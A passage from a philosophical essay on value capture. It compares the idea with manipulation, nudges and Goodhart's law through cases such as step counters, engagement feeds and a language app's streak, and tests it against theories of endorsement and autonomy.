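A more technical doubt is whether experience really changes people's values. Buckareff, in *Elijah Millgram, Practical Induction*, considers a drinker who has enjoyed many pints of Guinness and concludes that Guinness is worth drinking. The drinker may only have predicted that he will enjoy the next pint and combined that prediction with an existing desire for that sort of beer. Millgram replies that in unfamiliar situations people often have no existing desire to combine with such a prediction. Buckareff isn't sure that this reply is enough. Nguyen probably doesn't need to settle the dispute. Even if he always wanted to enjoy his weekends and only discovered that elegant climbs let him do so, he had to try both goals to find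 out, and someone fixed on the difficulty scale would not have tried both.

A ready-made value can also fit someone by luck. Ten thousand steps a day may have been right for Ruth when she bought her step counter. The trouble began later, when her knee started to hurt and the target stayed the same. Part of the harm of value capture is therefore the risk that the value will stop fitting, which grows as a person's life changes.

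How much people lose by adopting ready-made values also depends on what they would do otherwise. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Elijah Millgram on the Philosophical Life*, Millgram says that almost everyone, including professional philosophers, discounts their own experience when deciding what to do. If he is right, many people who don't use step counters or care about rankings aren't adjusting their values to their experience either, so they would lose less by adopting a metric than Nguyen would have.

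### In defence of ready-made values

Everyone gets values from other people, and Nguyen agrees that it would be odd to object to a value just because it came from outside. He says that groups, like individuals, adapt values. Improvising comedians, for example, have a rule that a performer should accept whatever a colleague suggests and build on it. They refined the rule over many performances, and it works well on stage, though Nguyen suspects it would be a disaster in analytic philosophy. He takes another example from the urbanist Jane Jacobs, who observed that people in crowded cities learn to value privacy and avoid needless eye contact, and that the eager friendliness of a small town would exhaust them. Both values are thoroughly social, and they fit the people who hold them.

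If the tailoring argument is right, careful reflection at the start doesn't make up for a failure to adjust later. Defenders of fitness trackers say that buyers reflect before they buy. This is a good answer to the charge of thoughtlessness, but it doesn't do much to show that the tracker's values fit the buyer, because buyers get the most useful evidence after the purchase. Despite her reading about step counters, Ruth couldn't have known how she would feel about walking two years later. Nguyen compares her sort of consent to accepting a phone's licence agreement, where the user really does agree but can only accept or reject the whole package.

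Replacing step counts with a better measure may not remove the problem. Nguyen's example is the hundred-point scale for wine. Professional tasters score wine without food, because a bottle that is superb with roast chicken may be overpowered by a peppery steak, and no stable score could reflect both. But for many drinkers, much of the pleasure comes from how a wine tastes with food. High scores increase sales, so winemakers have turned to big, fruity wines that do well in tastings but often add little to a meal. A panel could add a score for food, but that score would depend on which food the panel chose.

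The same problem is more serious in health. Drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, Nguyen argues that what counts as a healthy knee depends partly on what its owner wants to do. An Olympic sprinter may accept pain in old age for a chance at a medal in two years. Nguyen wants to keep climbing into his sixties, which means fairly regular ten-foot falls onto a mat, and he will accept some pain for that. Someone else may care most about walking without pain for as long as possible. With better measurement, all three could learn what a training plan will do to their knees, but they would still have to decide which result they prefer.

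Nguyen does not object to measurement where people's interests make little difference. Antibiotics work much the same way in most people, and a laboratory can check mechanically whether the bacteria are gone. So the reply about better metrics is partly right, because an improved metric can reduce the harm of capture, perhaps by a lot. But a single standard for everyone will still suit some people badly.

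Weak-willed people are a harder case for Nguyen, because without the Fitbit they would stop exercising rather than find a form of exercise tailored to them. The tailoring argument compares a captured value with one that its owner has adjusted, but Ruth's realistic alternative may have been another failed resolution. Compared with that, the counter probably did her good, at least until her knee began to hurt. Nguyen would presumably recommend a controlled proxy, but a person who reviews her target whenever she is tired will often find a reason to drop it, as Ridge's drinker would with his rule. *Seduced By The Machine* (Leslie, 2023) illustrates how the bargain can go wrong with a founder who hires a ruthless finance director to cut costs, and finds a year later that the director is running the company. The founder was right to want the cuts but needed a way to take back control afterwards,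 and the same seems true of Ruth.

Tailoring also takes time, money and some skill. Nguyen tried long-distance running, trail running, deadlifting and climbing before he understood what he liked about exercise. A parent with two jobs can't experiment like that, and it would be strange to call her simple step target a mistake. Since nobody can examine everything, most people will do best to tailor the values that shape a large part of their lives and adopt some of the others ready-made. These limits are an objection only to the view that people should tailor all their values, which a trade-off doesn't require.

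### Personalised metrics and the doubt about autonomy

A metric that adapted to each user might avoid this drawback altogether. Leslie thinks that personalisation in apps is necessarily crude because they serve millions of people at once. This is fair for a device that lowers a daily target from 10,000 steps to 7,000, since it still counts only steps. But an app could ask Ruth how she felt after each outing, detect from her answers that she dreaded the walks and loved the one swim, and start to count lengths of the pool. It might do this better than she would, since people can be slow to understand their own boredom.

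If such an app worked, the tailoring argument would have little to say against it. Nguyen values control over one's values for its results, and here Ruth would get the results without the control. He could still doubt that the company would adjust her goals for her benefit and not to keep her using the app. He could also doubt that an app can learn enough from her answers. Both are doubts about particular products, and a good enough product would meet them. (Ruth would also lose the easy comparison with her friends' step counts, so she might not want it.)

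Someone who thinks that people should shape their own values, whatever the results, would have a further objection. Nguyen dropped his own argument from autonomy, but he remains undecided about it and leaves open that someone might produce a better one. The published article isn't entirely consistent on this. In one footnote, Nguyen writes that devices like the Fitbit significantly undermine "procedural autonomy", which concerns how a person deliberates. The journal's abstract of Nguyen (2024) also describes value capture as handing over a core process of autonomy. The numbered argument above doesn't depend on either claim, and theories of autonomy differ on whether they are true.

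### Value swamping and value federalism

The humanities departments in Nguyen's example of value swamping wrote their own targets and still ended up without one for creative work. Nguyen uses the case to separate the effect of outside control from the effect of size. A group that sets its own targets can adapt them somewhat to its own experience, so swamping leaves more room for tailoring than capture does. But as the group grows, its members share less background and can agree only on aims that they all understand and can track. Their more private or local reasons are left out, even if everyone took part and approves of the outcome.

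This is sometimes well worth it, because cutting carbon emissions or raising vaccination rates requires very large numbers of people to work towards the same clear target. It is much harder to see what anyone would gain if a whole country shared one precise idea of fitness, good music or family life. Nguyen therefore proposes value federalism, by analogy with countries that make some laws nationally and leave others to states or towns. People would share some values with millions of others, share some with a small community and hold some alone. They would use the large-scale values in the projects that need them, without letting those values take over everything else.

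Grades show both the appeal of value federalism and a problem with it. A university may need standard grades to compare applicants from different schools, while a pupil may learn more from her teacher's comments. Under value federalism, she could have both without judging her education by her average. But while courts can step in when a national government exceeds its powers, a pupil has to limit the influence of her average herself, even though it is clearer, more satisfying and easier to explain to her parents than anything she might replace it with.

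### Value collapse

The tailoring argument assumes that experience will supply some evidence when a value fits badly. Nguyen has a separate worry, which he calls value collapse, about people who stop noticing that evidence. *Value Collapse* starts from the observation that values direct attention. Someone who cares about birds, for example, notices more of them. A very explicit value sharply limits what counts as important, so a person who holds it notices less of everything else. Nguyen (2020) argues in *Value Capture and Value Collapse* that people can then cut themselves off from experiences that might have helped their values develop. His article on value capture gives the example of a businessperson who thinks that only money matters and immediately dismisses art and philosophy because they don't pay.

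Leslie relays a similar point about searching for a house online. The buyer sets a price range and an area, and the site hides everything else, including the house she would have loved just outside those limits. She never finds out that her limits were wrong. A similar problem could also undermine a controlled proxy, because a Fitbit wearer who has paid attention only to steps will have little information to use when she reviews her target.

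Capture and collapse often occur together, though either can happen alone. A woman who invents her own target of 52 books a year hasn't taken it from anyone, but she may start avoiding long novels and stop noticing that she used to love them. Owen came to judge his photographs by their likes, but he wishes he didn't care about likes, which shows that he still notices something is wrong.

The abstract of another talk, *Value Collapse*, raises the question of whether the fault lies in bad metrics or in making values fully explicit at all. If explicitness is to blame, better metrics would not solve the problem, and neither would having the app count Ruth's swimming. Even with a goal that suited her this year, she would have less chance of discovering what might suit her next year.

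Attention to a narrow goal doesn't always have this effect, however. Someone who takes up walking only to raise her step count may come to know the birds along the canal, which she would never have seen if she had stayed at home. Millgram's Michelle found out what she wanted to do next while pursuing a very narrow aim set by her employer, which was to save the company the price of replacing a tree.

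## How value capture differs from persuasion and manipulation

Manipulation is a way of influencing someone, while value capture is a condition that a person can end up in through any kind of influence. Manipulation can lead to value capture, but so can honest advice, and a lot of manipulation doesn't. Ruth's and Owen's cases resemble manipulation because companies designed the step counter and the social network to keep people using them, and both users ended up pursuing a number. But Ruth knew what the counter would probably do to her and bought it for that reason, which people who are manipulated don't usually do.

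### Persuasion, coercion and nudges

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define rational persuasion as trying to influence people by offering reasons that they can think about and evaluate. A doctor might give a patient excellent reasons for walking 10,000 steps a day. If the patient then lives by that number for years without adapting it, this is value capture, even though the doctor only persuaded her.

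Coercion limits someone's options until the only rational choice is the one the coercer wants. An employer who fired anyone with a low step count would be coercing the staff. The employees would probably keep their old values, and some would fake their step counts.

A nudge is a deliberate change to the setting in which people choose, meant to steer them without forcing them. The term comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose best-known example is a cafeteria that puts the healthier food at eye level. For Susser and colleagues, a nutrition label is a harmless nudge because it helps people think, but the cafeteria display is plausibly manipulative because it works outside their awareness. Either could change what a pupil eats for lunch without changing her views about food. A nudge can also lead to value capture. For example, a fitness tracker might come preset to a goal of 10,000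 steps, and an owner who never changes the setting may come to define a good day by that number.

### Three accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten everyday tactics that people call manipulation, including charm, nagging, guilt trips and making someone doubt her own judgment. Some of these work by trickery and others by pressure, so it is hard to find anything they all share. A few philosophers think no definition will cover them all.

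Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by trying to work out what was affecting them. For example, a psychiatrist who puts a banner with the practice's contact details on a health website is unlikely to manipulate anyone. Showing the advertisement only to people who seem from their data to be depressed, at the times of day when they probably feel worst, would be manipulative.

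This account has trouble with guilt trips. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father, who thinks the city is dangerous, spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels terrible and cancels, although she can see what he is doing. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator has usually tried to hide the tactic and failed. That may be true of some guilt trips, but Klenk also cites Moti Gorin's example of a man who wants a promotion and tries to get his rival, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again. He drinks in front of her, describes the pleasures of being drunk, and makes no secret of why. She relapses and he gets the job. It would be odd to deny that he manipulated her, even though his plan never depended on secrecy.

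Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) compares manipulation to operating a person's psychological levers, which are belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. To manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from its ideal setting. In one example, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack mentions possible layoffs at Jill's firm so that she will be too anxious to resist him. Her worry may be reasonable, but it is irrelevant to the decision.

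Noggle judges manipulation by the settings the influencer believes to be ideal, because he wants manipulation to parallel lying, and someone who sincerely says something false isn't lying. An advertiser who sincerely believes in an emotional appeal therefore doesn't manipulate anybody, however misguided the appeal. Noggle accepts this, though he reports that some people find it counterintuitive.

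Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* offers several counterexamples. In one, a politician who doesn't care about the environment learns that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins. The voters' beliefs meet every ideal, and she never wanted them to fall short of one, yet Klenk thinks she manipulated them. Some readers will feel that she only persuaded them insincerely. Emotional blackmail is harder to explain away. Mark, a horrible cook, tells his wife Carola to eat the lunch he made or he will hurt himself. If he means it, her belief is true and her fear is appropriate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle now accounts for such pressure by saying that it gets people to act against their better judgment. This fits someone who gives in to nagging, but Carola may correctly judge that eating a bad lunch is better than risking Mark hurting himself.

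On Klenk's own account, someone acts manipulatively if he aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether the method reveals to her any reasons she has for it. If the method revealed no reasons, a persuader would look for another, while a manipulator would carry on as long as it worked. The politician fails this test, as do Mark and the man who wanted the promotion. A company that puts up a poster about a new medicine can pass it without caring about everyone who walks past, provided that it chose the poster because it shows people the medicine's real benefits. Klenk first called the manipulator's attitude carelessness, but changed the word to indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* because manipulators can plan very carefully.

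A lot of innocent behaviour seems to meet both of Klenk's conditions. A man wears a good suit to a job interview because he wants the panel to think well of him. They can learn almost nothing from the suit about how he works, and he would wear it whether or not they could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar example against the view that all non-rational influence is manipulation, and the example appears to count against Klenk's view too. Klenk concedes that his account counts many dealings between buyers and sellers as manipulation, but replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. Parents often manipulate small children, for instance. The reply is consistent, but it means that calling a product manipulative no longer helps us much in deciding whether to object to it.

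### Five points of comparison

The table compares the three accounts with value capture. Its answers about consent are partly inferences, since none of the three definitions of manipulation mentions consent.

| | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Leading astray (Noggle) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Value capture (Nguyen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it need an influencer with intent? | Yes, to influence covertly | Yes, to make someone fall short of an ideal | Yes, to influence, though not to mislead | No |
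| Must it be hidden? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Must it bypass reasoning? | It must escape conscious scrutiny | No | No | No |
| Must it change values? | No | No | No | Yes, a supplied value must come to dominate |
| Can the person consent? | In advance, but hardly at the time | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the cost remains |

Value capture can happen without anyone trying to influence people's values, as it did with the Human Development Index. Manipulation requires at least someone trying to get something from someone else, though Klenk allows that people may sulk or charm others without quite realising what they are doing.

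Value capture doesn't require secrecy, which would often hinder it, because part of a ranking's appeal is that everyone can see it. People may fail to notice that their values have changed, but not because anyone hid the change from them.

Someone with a captured value can reason carefully. An applicant who wants only the highest-ranked school may build a spreadsheet of her chances at the top twenty. She took her aim from the ranking and works out the rest herself. A manipulator can also rely on his victim's reasoning. Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, feeds Othello misleading evidence that his wife is unfaithful and lets him draw the conclusion.

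Value capture requires a particular kind of change in a person's values, and manipulation does not. Manipulation may affect only one purchase, and even when it changes someone's values, it need not capture them. Klenk imagines Zaire, an expert in online marketing who has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why she is seeing them but still begins to doubt her decision. If the doubt grew into a wish for children, the advertisements would have changed what she valued. This would not be value capture, because she would not have adopted someone else's ready-made standard, and her idea of family life could be entirely her own.

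Consent matters differently in manipulation and value capture. People who go to a magic show agree to let the magician mislead them, so they have no complaint afterwards. Ruth agreed to the effect of her step counter, but her knee hurts as much as if someone had tricked her into buying it. The comparison also suggests that a lack of reflection better describes what goes wrong in hidden manipulation than in capture. Hidden influence deprives people of the chance to think properly about a choice before they make it, whereas Ruth had that chance and used it.

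### Capture and manipulation, apart and together

The Human Development Index is the clearest case of capture without manipulation, since its makers openly warned people not to take it too seriously. Under Klenk's test, the editors of the law school rankings are manipulating applicants if they would print any list that sold copies, but not if they publish the list because it helps applicants compare schools. The list and its effect on applicants might be the same in both cases.

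A false countdown timer is manipulation without capture. A shop's website says that an offer on headphones will end in nine minutes, but the timer restarts for every visitor. The shopper has a false belief about the deadline and feels rushed for no good reason. She doesn't know that the shop made the deadline up, and the shop cares only whether the timer gets her to buy. This is manipulation on all three accounts. But she still wants headphones for listening to music, as she did before she saw the timer. If she visits the site again the next day, she will be annoyed, but the timer may have no further effect on her.

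Manipulation and value capture can also happen together. Susser and colleagues describe how Uber reminded drivers who tried to log off of their progress towards an earnings goal, and how Lyft set drivers game-like challenges and gave them stars and badges. Suppose a driver signed up so that she could pay her rent and still be home for dinner. If the company sends the reminder to exploit her wish to finish what she has started, and she doesn't realise this, the company is manipulating her. If she starts to think of a good week as one with a full row of badges, she has undergone value capture as well. Susser and colleagues add that not all such practices are manipulative, since many people probably understand what they are facing. Value capture could still happen to a driver who understood these practices.

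### Engagement-driven feeds

Owen's social network orders posts by predicted engagement. Nobody at the company chose to show him the holiday pictures that made him envious, and its engineers may never have thought about envy. Noggle would probably not call this manipulation if the engineers believe that people enjoy whatever they spend time on. Susser and colleagues would need evidence that the company meant to influence Owen covertly and to exploit his weaknesses to call it manipulation.

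Klenk's account requires much less for manipulation. The company aims to influence Owen, because it wants him to stay and respond, and it chose to rank by predicted engagement because of how that affects whether users do so. If it would have used that method whether or not the method showed Owen any reason to stay, it is manipulating him. Klenk applies the same test to notifications. An app is manipulative if it sends them to increase engagement "no matter what", but not if it sends them to show users a reason to meditate or read a message. So a feed can be manipulative even though nobody intends to mislead anyone. Somebody must at least be trying to affect what users do, however, so a club that lists its members' messages by date just to keep them in order is not manipulating its members.

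The company might answer that every feed has to put something first. Defenders of nudges make a similar argument about cafeterias, which have to put some food at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man travelling to a job interview on a packed subway train. Passengers are bound to bump into each other, but that doesn't excuse him for deliberately bumping a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

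Klenk also considers whether the software itself could be the manipulator, and doubts that machines can influence people without manipulating them. He argued in 2021 that most artificially intelligent systems couldn't even understand causes, let alone what a reason is. This still seems to fit a system that only predicts clicks, but it poorly describes current chatbots, which can set out the reasons for and against buying something. A company could still train a chatbot to use whatever words keep people talking, though.

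Even if Klenk is right about feeds, his definition covers only the manipulator's side, and he says himself that it doesn't explain what happens to the person being manipulated. Value capture explains part of what happens to that person. Two people might scroll through the same feed until one in the morning. The first thinks she has wasted her evening, so the feed has changed what she did but not how she judges it. The second, Owen, thinks it was a good evening because his photograph got sixty likes.

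Even if the company started choosing posts with real concern for its users' reasons, Owen might go on judging his photographs by their likes for as long as the site displayed the likes. Fixing the manipulation would not necessarily undo the capture. White (2024) goes further in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, rejecting the common claim that platforms control people's attention and attributing the harm to value collapse instead.

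### Goodhart's law and other related ideas

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. A law school can raise its average admission test score by offering scholarships to high scorers, and so rise in the rankings without improving its teaching. This is a problem with the measure, and it would arise even if every dean despised the rankings. Value capture is a problem with how a person uses a measure, and it may occur even when the measure works well. Nguyen was miserable pursuing higher grades on the climbing scale, although the scale still measured difficulty accurately.

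Adaptive preferences are wants that people have reduced to fit what is available, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Capture often increases wants instead. Denise wants much more than she would without her feeds. The two overlap when, for example, a man in a dull job gives up on finding interesting work and begins to care about his monthly sales target because the job offers nothing else to care about.

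In the tradition Nguyen discusses, alienated people are divided against themselves and can't identify with what they do. This fits Owen, who wishes he didn't care about likes, much better than Denise. Nguyen also distances himself from Marx's version of the idea, because he thinks a fully socialist bureaucracy could capture people's values too.

Value drift is a gradual change in someone's values, whatever the cause. It includes tailoring, as when Nguyen's taste in jazz moved away from his friend's. Capture can be part of a drift, but it can also happen quickly, and the problem afterwards may be that the value never changes again.

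### A language app's daily streak

Nguyen mentions Duolingo, a language app whose users hope its points and levels will get them to study. Language apps can also display a streak, the number of consecutive days the user has done a lesson. In the simplest version, missing one day resets the streak to zero. Suppose Tomas starts using such an app to learn Portuguese because he wants to talk to his mother-in-law in Lisbon.

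On Tomas's first day, the company tells him that a little practice every day works better than an hour on Sundays. This is rational persuasion if the company believes it and tells him for that reason. A reminder preset for 7 p.m. that he can switch off is a nudge. If his employer made a hundred-day streak a condition of keeping his job, that would be coercion, and he might hand the phone to his son to keep the streak going.

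Around day 200, the app starts sending him a picture of its mascot in tears whenever he hasn't practised by late evening. He knows what the picture is for, so this isn't hidden influence, unless the company has also worked out that he gives in most easily after half past ten and times the picture to match. On Noggle's account, the designers are manipulating him if they think it is silly to feel guilty about a cartoon, but not if they sincerely believe that he ought to feel bad about neglecting his Portuguese. On Klenk's account, they are manipulating him if they tried a dozen pictures and kept the one that brought the most people back, without caring whether it reminded anyone why they were learning.

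Whether the streak has captured Tomas is a separate question from whether the company manipulated him. For the first few months he used the streak as a controlled proxy, checking now and then whether he could follow more of what his mother-in-law said on the phone. By day 400 he is doing the easiest lesson he can find at five to midnight, and he has cut short a call with her to fit it in. He still says that he is learning Portuguese to talk to her, which makes this application capture. It could have happened with a bare counter and no mascot. He chose the app for its streak, so he can't easily say that anyone forced it on him, but having chosen it doesn't bring him any closer to a conversation in Portuguese. His sister uses the same app and gives in to the same crying mascot about as often as he does. After a holiday in Porto she decides that she knows enough to order dinner, and deletes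 the app. If the company manipulated Tomas, it manipulated her too, but the streak never captured her.

Goodhart's law applies to the easy lessons. A long streak was a fair sign of progress while people studied properly, but it becomes a worse one as they start doing easy lessons to protect it. The same would happen if Tomas didn't care about the streak itself and only wanted a prize the company had attached to it.

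If his mother-in-law stopped calling and he decided that he had never wanted to speak the language, only to do the exercises, he would have an adaptive preference. If he came to dread the lessons and felt that the habit had nothing to do with him, he would be alienated, though he might just as well look forward to them all day. If he discovered fado, the traditional songs of Lisbon, and began studying to understand the lyrics, his values would have drifted, and he would have a good reason to stop doing the easiest lessons.

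## Tests for whether an absorbed value is one's own

People often defend a value they absorbed from outside by saying that it is theirs now. Denise could say this about wanting a six-figure income and a house by thirty. Nguyen's definition of value capture does not settle whether she would be right. Philosophers use the term "endorsement" for the relation that makes a value a person's own. They disagree about whether endorsement depends on what the person thinks of the value now, how she came to have it, or what she would do if it stopped serving her. If one of their tests also picked out the harmful cases of capture, it might revive the autonomy argument that Nguyen gave up.

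### Wanting to want it

The best-known test comes from Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients, without wanting to take it. Frankfurt is more interested in second-order volitions, which a person has when she wants a particular desire to move her to act. He calls a creature without second-order volitions a "wanton". It may plan cleverly how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act.

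Frankfurt compares three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The first hates it, fights it and always loses, so the craving moves him against his will. The second, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, never considers whether he wants to have the craving. The third is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew the craving if it faded. Frankfurt thinks this willing addict lacks free will, since he would take the drug whatever he thought about it. But Frankfurt also thinks he takes it freely and has made the desire his own.

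Owen, who wishes he didn't care about likes, resembles the addict who fights his addiction and loses. Ruth resembles the willing addict. She bought her step counter to strengthen a desire she found too weak, and she would buy it again. Denise also passes Frankfurt's test, as long as she wants her ambitions to move her. Frankfurt says in a footnote that people can form second-order volitions without seriously considering what is at stake, so a value can pass his test even if its owner has neither reflected on it carefully nor adjusted it.

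Gerald Dworkin developed a similar theory in the 1970s, but he also required that nobody had manipulated the person into approving of her desires. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he put less weight on approval and more on the capacity to question one's desires and change them accordingly. Ruth is harder to judge by this later test, because she questioned her desire before she bought the counter, but when her physiotherapist gave her a reason to change it, the change lasted a week.

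The verdict on Ruth also depends on how one describes what she wants. She wants to be motivated by concern for her health, and believes she is. Yet on evenings when her knee hurts, she goes out because she is 3,000 steps short. She would readily say she approves of caring about her health, but might hesitate to say she approves of walking to meet a step target against medical advice. As in other cases of application capture, if asked whether she approves of what motivates her, she will probably answer about the old value.

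### Judging it good

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) distinguishes valuing something from wanting it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, although he sees nothing good in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say, in a cool and honest moment, define a good, fulfilling and defensible life. She acts unfreely when her desires move her to do something other than what she judges best.

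Watson's distinction applies to attitudes people pick up from those around them, as well as to anger and hunger. Someone brought up to believe that divorce is always wrong may feel guilty about leaving a marriage she sees no reason to continue. She may even think the words "divorce is wicked." On Watson's view, her aversion is still only a desire, because it conflicts with her own judgment.

Owen's embarrassment over a picture with four likes could be an attitude of this sort. But his judgment changes with the likes, since he decides afterwards that the picture wasn't much good. Watson discusses desires that colour a person's judgment only while they last. If Owen looks at the picture next spring and thinks it is good again, his verdict on the evening was a distortion of that kind. If he never does, he judges each photograph by its likes and also judges that likes don't matter, and it is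 unclear which of these judgments to count as his.

Ruth may do worse here than on Frankfurt's test. If she had to explain what a healthy life is, she would probably mention climbing stairs without pain before 10,000 steps, and she could then see that her evening walks no longer fit that account. But if she has come to define health by the count, she would find no mismatch. Denise could give a fluent account of the good life, and she lives by it.

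### The regress

Watson also objects to Frankfurt that a second-order volition is itself a desire, so adding one to a conflict only adds another desire. Owen wants to post whatever will get likes, and he also wants not to be moved by that desire. If the second desire has the authority to represent him because it is about the first, then a third desire about the second should have even more authority, and so on without end. And if he doesn't care which of his second-order desires prevails, he is a wanton at the second level.

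Frankfurt anticipated this problem and replied that a person can identify with a desire decisively, so that her commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and no further question arises. Someone who wants without reservation to concentrate on his work can properly refuse to discuss whether he wants to want to want it. Watson finds this arbitrary if it only means that the person declines to consider further orders of desire. If the commitment itself makes the desire her own, the hierarchy is unnecessary, because people can commit themselves directly to a course of action. Watson thinks they usually do, asking which option is most worth pursuing and seldom starting by inspecting their desires.

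A similar objection applies to Watson. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, he has only moved the regress from desires to values unless he gives some reason to believe that people can evaluate themselves correctly. Denise wants holidays that other people envy, and she judges that a good life includes them. If her wish needs support, her judgment seems to need it just as much.

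Watson would answer, in part, that nobody can step back from all her values at once, because she would have none left to judge them by. That seems right, and it limits how much anyone can demand of Denise. It also shows why she is so hard to criticise by her own values. She absorbed her ends before she had worked out any of her own, so she can examine each one only by the others she absorbed.

### Wholehearted capture

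Even if the regress were solved, Frankfurt's and Watson's tests would still depend on finding a conflict within the person, and value capture can remove that conflict. Nguyen's example of a capitalist wholly devoted to money raises this problem. Owen fails the tests because part of him still objects to being guided by likes. If he stopped objecting, he would pass, even though nothing else about his life had improved. A company that wanted its users to pass would have a motive to remove their last doubts.

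One could reply that Owen would be better off without his regret, and that being wholehearted about a value is enough to make it one's own. This reply has some merit, since Denise isn't confused and it would be presumptuous to tell her that she secretly wants something else. But if wholeheartedness is enough, then endorsing a value doesn't protect a person against value capture, and a critic has to object to it on other grounds. Nguyen's tailoring argument does this, because it doesn't depend on whether Denise's values are her own.

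### Feeds and self-understanding

Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, uses Frankfurt's theory to ask whether social media feeds prevent people from being authentic. Brown treats authenticity as having several dimensions and concentrates on two, volitional alignment and self-understanding. Volitional alignment means acting on the desires one reflectively endorses. A lawyer who took up law to please her parents, but really wants to paint, lacks it. Self-understanding means knowing one's second-order desires, or knowing oneself well enough to form suitable ones. The lawyer needs this too, since she can't act on a wish to paint until she recognises it.

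Brown argues that feeds threaten alignment because the systems that order them rely on behaviour, which is a poor guide to what people endorse. Suppose someone scrolling a feed stops at a video for twelve seconds. He may enjoy such videos and want more of them. He may think the video a waste of time even though it caught his eye, or he may have watched it because he hated it. He may not have been watching at all, because his wife was talking to him. A system that records only the twelve seconds can't distinguish these cases. Brown credits the general point to the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that observers can't infer people's preferences from their choices. Someone who sees a smoker light up can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or is ashamed of having bought another packet.

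This describes Owen's situation well but not Denise's. Brown's argument depends on a second-order desire that the feed ignores, and Denise approves of what her feed shows her. If the system asked what she wanted to see, she would ask for more of the same. Better information about what users endorse should therefore help people at odds with their feeds, but do little for people whose feeds have already supplied what they endorse.

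Brown is more hopeful about self-understanding. In one of the article's invented cases, Hao, a bisexual man who has been with his wife since his early twenties, notices that his feed contains a lot of material for LGBTQ+ people, which leads him to explore a side of himself that had faded. The BBC journalist Ellie House reported something similar in 2023, after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes to her.

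The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to "listening to algorithms" about one's own mind. His example is a health band that infers its wearer's mood from her tone of voice. If she concludes that she is angry just because the band reports it, she has handed over a question that was hers to settle. Brown answers that Hao and House took their feeds as a reason to ask a question, which they then answered themselves. Owen, by contrast, treats the number of likes as the answer to whether his photograph is good.

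Even a question can mislead if it rests on a mistake. Farah, another of Brown's characters, grew up in a conservative Muslim family and now thinks of herself as a progressive. Her feed is full of posts for conservative Muslim women. She concludes from this that she behaves like one, and reduces contact with her relatives. But the system may have picked the posts only because many Muslims live in her part of London. Brown therefore thinks people need to know why they see what they see, especially what a platform means by "users like you".

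The two dimensions are also in tension, as Brown admits. If House had controlled her playlists so tightly that she never heard anything she hadn't requested, her feeds would have matched her existing desires, but she might have learned less about herself. Brown thinks a well-designed system could avoid this, for instance by telling users which groups they resemble and asking whether they want more of what those groups enjoy.

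Self-understanding, as Brown describes it, includes knowing which surroundings suit one's personality, whose company one enjoys and what kinds of challenge one likes. It is therefore relevant to whether a value fits. Denise could have perfect volitional alignment without ever having found out whether she likes the holidays that other people envy.

### How the value arose

Farah would have acted differently if she had known where her feed came from. Some philosophers think that a value's origin matters in much the same way, but Frankfurt disagrees. He imagines that someone has deliberately made the willing addict an addict, and holds that the addict and that person may both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, like two people who each flick a switch for the same light at the same moment. If so, Ruth and the manufacturer could both be fully responsible for her walks.

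Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains the standard counterexample to tests that look only at a person's present attitudes. Ann is a philosopher who has worked out over many years that she wants to devote herself to philosophy. Her colleague Beth is just as gifted but has other interests. Their dean wants more output, so he has brainwashers implant Ann's values in Beth overnight. Beth wakes up as wholehearted about philosophy as Ann, so these tests treat the two alike. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous in this respect and Beth isn't, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life. He adds that Beth can't practically get rid of the new values and didn't arrange the procedure herself.

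Ruth passes because of that last qualification, since she arranged for her step counter to influence her. Owen came to care about likes over months in which he could see the numbers and could have thought about their effect on him. He made little use of his capacities, but it is difficult to argue that anyone bypassed them. Denise is harder to judge because she was a teenager, with some ability to evaluate what she saw but little practice.

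John Christman's historical test depends on how a person came to have a desire or value. According to Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, Christman started from Frankfurt's and Dworkin's theories and added history to deal with problems in Frankfurt's. In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman (1991) counts a desire as autonomous if the person didn't resist its development when she attended to the process, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. *Defending Historical Autonomy* (Christman, 1993) extends the idea from desires to values and character traits.

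In his later book *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman asks whether a person would feel alienated from a trait if she reflected on it in a variety of situations, in light of her life story. Being alienated means feeling constrained by the trait and firmly wanting to reject it. A woman with deep religious commitments may therefore be autonomous even if she could never bring herself to give them up.

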